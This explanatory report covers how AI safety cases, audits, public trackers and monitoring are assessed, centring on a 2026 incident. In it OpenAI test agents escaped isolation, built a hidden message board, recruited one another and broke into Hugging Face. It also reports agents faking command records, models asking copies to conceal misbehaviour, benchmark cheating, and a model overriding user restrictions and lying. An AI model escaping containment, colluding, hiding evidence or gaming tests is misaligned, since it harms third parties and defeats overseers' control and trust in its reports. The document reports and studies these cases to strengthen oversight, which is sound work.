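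Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a grader reads the reasoning and penalises bad plans, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning. The company's leaders have since proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want the criteria for the first limit to focus on monitoring, which they have found harder as models become more capable.

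### Looking at parts or at the whole organisation

Engineers have traditionally looked for danger one component at a time. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list how each part can fail and what each failure would cause. In a fault tree, they work back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. For an AI company, this would mean testing the model, the monitor and the stop command separately. Such tests are easy to repeat and can produce failure rates, but they can miss harm that occurs when every part works as designed.

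Suppose a monitor takes 30 minutes to review an agent's work, staff take 20 minutes to assess the alert, and a manager takes 15 minutes to approve a shutdown. Each step meets its time target and the stop command works, but the agent does the damage at minute 40 and the command doesn't come until minute 65.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for exactly this kind of problem. Analysts draw the organisation as a set of controllers, the orders they give and the information that comes back to them. For each order, they ask how it could be unsafe, for instance because it comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an invented but typical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent, working from public documents:

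| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Component-by-component analysis | Parts that fail, and sometimes how often | Harm from interactions between working parts |
| STECA, a check of the planned controls | Duties with no named owner | What the company actually does |
| STPA | Late orders, and missing or delayed information | Controls that wear down in ordinary use |
| FRAM, a study of everyday variation | Several controls weakening together | A model that deliberately adapts to the controls |

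STECA produced about 50 findings. Public frameworks do not name who assesses catastrophic risk or who can pause or restrict a model. They name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may have assigned these duties without publishing them.

The FRAM analysis revealed a shared cause of error that is easy to miss in a list of sub-claims. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to access rules, turn off alerts that never catch anything, and review more code without more reviewers. Each change may be reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster weakens all the controls at once, so a safety case that treats them as independent becomes less accurate every month. A model upgrade can have the same effect immediately if the monitoring was set up for the previous model.

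The researchers haven't shown that any of this happens in a real company, and other analysts might have drawn the system differently. They also didn't rank the dangers because they had no data on frequency or severity. A developer has those data and could use the systems methods to find dangerous interactions, then component tests to measure the parts involved. Carlucci and colleagues also want regular figures on how controls perform, such as the time from an alert to an intervention. Summaries would be public, and an auditor would see the full data in confidence.

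### When developers write their own case

A developer that writes its own safety case wants to conclude that its model is safe. Its staff can keep looking until they find supporting evidence, and they face no penalty for leaving doubts uninvestigated. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks that outside auditors wouldn't solve this, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under great pressure to let work continue, and companies might then carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He would prefer simpler restrictions for now, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

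A fixed delay is easier to enforce than a judgement about an argument, but it applies equally to safe and dangerous models. Regulators could use both, and would still need a way to assess a model when the delay ends.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that someone at the developer has to write the first version, because the developer has the evidence, and that others can then challenge it. OpenAI's guidelines call for "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company has also agreed to let Apollo Research test four specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards. Such narrow claims are easier to refute than a general assurance of safety. But reviewers' access also matters. METR staff had only the internal version of Anthropic's August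 report to work from when they reviewed its misalignment section (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

Anthropic's change of rating shows that a developer's own assessment can go against its interests. But the company still released Opus 5.5 less than six weeks later. The rating would be a stronger check if Anthropic said in advance which level would stop a release and which test results would put a model at that level.

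## Checking an assessment from outside and against real incidents

A reviewer outside the company can check a developer's assessment by working through five questions:

1. What exactly did the developer claim, and for which model, users and safeguards?
2. What did the developer let the reviewer see?
3. Which results can someone else repeat?
4. What did the assessment leave out?
5. What later event would prove it wrong?

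In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and the two smaller models in its family High in cybersecurity, and claimed that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The claim covers the models as customers would get them.

Reviewers had different kinds of access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how specialists in biological risk tested the model before release with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. In its review, METR warned that a model might learn to evade monitoring, and that nobody can rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Another team with SecureBio's access could repeat its benchmark runs, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the company's search for incidents in its staff's use of the model.

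The claim does not cover OpenAI's internal tests, some of which ran without the launch safeguards. A major attack by a customer who had got past those safeguards would count against the claim, but on a strict reading, an attack by OpenAI's own agents during a test would not. An attack of this second kind began two days after OpenAI published the card.

### Who can do the checking

Outside checks differ in what reviewers can see, whom they depend on and what they can do about a bad result:

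| Form of check | Access | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Unreleased models, and secret knowledge of real attackers | No need for the developer's money, but open to political pressure | Can restrict a release if the law allows it |
| Specialists the developer brings in | Whatever the developer grants | They may want to be invited back | Advice, and publication if the contract permits |
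| Evaluators embedded in the company | Staff, internal models and records | Close working relations with the people they assess | Depends on the agreement |
| Public trackers | Models that anyone can use | Free to publish, but may sell services to developers | Customers can go elsewhere |
| Audits required by law | Whatever the law specifies | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Penalties, if the law provides them |

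Only governments have so far been able to stop a release against a developer's wishes. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that a US export-control directive was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI accepted limits on its own preview as a short-term step, but argued that such limits keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them.

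METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access and computing credits from developers. It lists 22 assessments and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. If the developer of a closed model stopped cooperating with METR, METR could test little more than an ordinary customer could.

METR also struggles to find staff. Business Standard reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, attributes this to a shortage of talent rather than money. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months, but more funding can't quickly increase the number of people who can judge the most advanced models and are willing to work outside the companies that build them.

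Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both deal with outside audits. A compulsory audit doesn't depend on the developer's invitation, but a developer that can choose its auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself. Compulsory audits would also increase demand for the few evaluators METR is trying to hire. If a law took effect before there were enough of them, many audits might be superficial.

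### A public tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to get a better score. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, followed by two Claude models at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Press reports of the results differ in places, so anyone choosing a model should check the tracker itself.

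One failure in 25 scenarios would be 4%, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios several times or averaged partial scores to get 0.8%. Either way, the result depends on only 25 scenarios. Even a model that never cheated in 25 unrelated scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is therefore weak evidence about which model is less likely to cheat elsewhere. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to come from the small number of scenarios.

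Another benchmark measures how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack on Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 150 attempts would succeed about 21% of the time. A low rate after 15 attacks is therefore much less reassuring when attackers can automate their attempts than when they are casual.

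Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also sells to companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its platform, and its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists nine system cards for Claude models that Gray Swan's research informed. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. NVIDIA's poor result on hidden instructions suggests that its involvement didn't inflate its score there. The larger concern is that if NVIDIA's next model does much better, outsiders won't know whether NVIDIA made it safer or simply knew the tests well.

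### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test of the kind developers use to assess risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company had agents attempt ExploitGym, a set of hard hacking tasks, in environments it believed were isolated. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages. They got onto the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test.

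OpenAI had relied on three assumptions, and all of them failed:

| Assumption | What OpenAI had done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agents would keep to their tasks | Invested in finding and fixing ways to cheat | Agents looked for ways to cheat and drew others in |
| The test was isolated | Tested and validated the environment | Agents combined previously unknown flaws to get out |
| Monitors would catch misbehaviour | Monitored many training runs and most internal coding work | The monitors did not run on these tests |

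Training had probably made the first assumption less reliable. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during the run and that the training had then rewarded it.

The design of the test contributed too. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and OpenAI had given the agents no good way to stop. Evaluators who want to know how a model handles impossible tasks should include some deliberately, under close supervision. Otherwise, they should find and remove the impossible tasks.

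OpenAI had warnings well before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, a team there saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security staff who dealt with it cleared the board as a side effect. The leaders responsible for that response did not know the board existed. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents rebuilt the board. They began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

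The incident doesn't directly refute OpenAI's published assessment. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, although most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but the system card's claim was about launch safeguards, which OpenAI had not applied to the test. The incident does show that a reader could infer little from the card about the danger from OpenAI's models as a whole.

The models' tendencies were already known. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi concluded from the system card that Sol was too willing to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying. Two weeks before the attack, METR's review mentioned incidents at OpenAI in which a model had tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI also knew that its models were good at hacking. No published assessment combined these findings to examine what would happen if thousands of such agents ran in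 a test with reduced safeguards and no monitor reading their reasoning.

### What OpenAI learned from its own data

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which is strong evidence that a model's behaviour depends on its surroundings. The reduction is less reassuring for tests with many agents. If 5% of agents would attack the infrastructure without those protections and 0.05% would with them, the number of attackers among 20,000 agents falls from 1,000 to 10. Ten may still be enough to cause another incident, since a single agent started the main message board that hundreds later used.

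OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it knew about the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, this result resembles team A's success with the eight models it had already seen. A better check would have outsiders stage a different kind of misbehaviour to see whether the monitors catch it.

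OpenAI has since made a promise that outsiders could check in a similar way. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could trigger an alert without warning at three in the morning and time the response.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That seems right, since OpenAI had tested its environment and still missed the flaws the agents found. A developer can't show that its software has no unknown flaws, but it can plan for isolation to fail sometimes and make sure someone notices when it does.

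### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

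OpenAI describes agents trying to look up solutions as a primary driver of the incident, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked. Many already had the right answer but feared that the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Hiding the answers better would deal with the motive OpenAI describes but do little about the other.

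The five questions apply to this investigation as well:

- The claims concern how the agents behaved and reasoned, mostly between 7 and 13 July.
- The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. If they had read them all themselves on those six days, each would have had to get through about 72 very long transcripts a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
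- Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because the transcripts are confidential.
- OpenAI set the scope. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that it excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and OpenAI's plans to fix the problems.
- Evidence that many agents set out to deceive people would count against the findings, since the researchers saw this only rarely.

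In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All of these cases were small and easy to spot, but a reviewer who relies on records that agents can alter needs a second source, such as logs from a system the agents can't access.

OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of computing credits and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. The same worry can influence any investigation that depends on a developer's invitation.

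The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to go further and cover root causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Aircraft accident investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence and publish their findings without the airline's consent. AI investigators with similar powers could ask the questions that OpenAI ruled out.

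### Two other cases

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during tests. The first assumption to fail was that the tests were isolated from real systems, because the company had set them up incorrectly. A "very low" rating for the risk of sabotage by a model covers little of this danger, because a model that believes it is attacking a practice target can break into a real company without intending to act against its developer. The assessment would need a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the test can't reach real systems.

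The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. Here the failed assumption was about the model's behaviour. If each action came from a different run, about 16% of the runs contained one, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 23%. If some runs contained several actions, the share is smaller. These figures are more useful than a report of a single incident because they include the number of runs. However, they describe only one set of tasks, which may have been more likely than ordinary work to prompt unsanctioned actions.

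### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover everything that users will do, so developers and their customers also need to watch systems in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as NIST AI 800-4, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops on how to do this. They divide monitoring into six kinds. The examples in the last column, for a bank's customer-service assistant, are invented:

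| Kind | Question | What the bank might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of answers that are correct this month |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages and response times |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often staff pass on a wrong answer unchecked |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | How often a caller gets someone else's account details |
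| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Share of conversations stored as the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Whether some groups of customers stop getting help |

The main obstacle to most of these measures is that no one party has all the information. The developer often doesn't know what the bank does with the model's answers, and if the model is downloadable, the developer may see nothing of how it is used. The bank sees its customers' complaints but doesn't know how the model was trained or when it changed. Sharing records would help, but they may contain personal data, and even the time and details of an incident can reveal who was involved.

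Workshop participants were also unsure what to do when monitoring finds something odd, and where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. OpenAI had this problem in May 2026, when one team's observation did not reach the people who needed it.

For cybercrime, a developer could track how many accounts it closes for criminal use, which steps of an attack their users wanted help with, and how long it took to detect them. An assessor could then compare these records with the experts' estimates in a risk model. If the experts expected AI to help mostly with getting into networks, but criminals mostly use it to write ransom demands, the risk model needs revising. Criminals the developer hasn't caught may behave differently, though.

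### Why counts of incidents are not rates

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents. They are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but a rising count doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Suppose a database receives 40 reports about a kind of system in one year and 120 in the next (all the figures are invented):

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 120 |
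| Share of incidents that anyone reports | 10% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 400 | 600 |
| Uses | 10 million | 60 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 40 | 10 |

Suppose that reports of incidents triple while use grows sixfold and the share of incidents that people report doubles. The chance that a given use ends in an incident has then fallen by three quarters. If use had stayed constant, that chance would have risen by half. In practice, nobody outside the AI companies knows the number of uses, and nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

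That share depends heavily on media attention. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring relies on news coverage, so a fault in a famous model is more likely to enter the records than the same fault in an obscure one. The databases also use different criteria for what to include.

The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes hazards as well as incidents. On 10 April 2026 it listed OECD's *US and UK Regulators Warn Banks of AI Model Mythos' Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Four days later it listed OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Models Raise Global Security Concerns* (2026), which covers worries about the same model and one from OpenAI. According to that entry's AI-generated summary, no actual harm had occurred. Both entries are reasonable records of public concern, but anyone who added them to a total of harmful events would have counted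 the same worry as two harms when none had occurred.

Near misses are mostly absent from such records, although they are often the most useful events to learn from. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They define an incident as an event with consequences such as injury, property loss or the infringement of rights. OpenAI's agents probably caused none of these when they first reached the internet in May, so a database using that definition would have had no entry until they later caused damage.

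An incident rate can be misleading even when the number of runs is known, because the runs may not be independent. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 that attacked were at most 3.5% of them. But the agents recruited one another, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. The number of attackers might have been zero if the first agent had given up on its impossible task, or several thousand if the message board had been busier. A developer that reports such an incident should therefore state how many agents it ran, whether they could communicate, and how many separate tests had no such incident.
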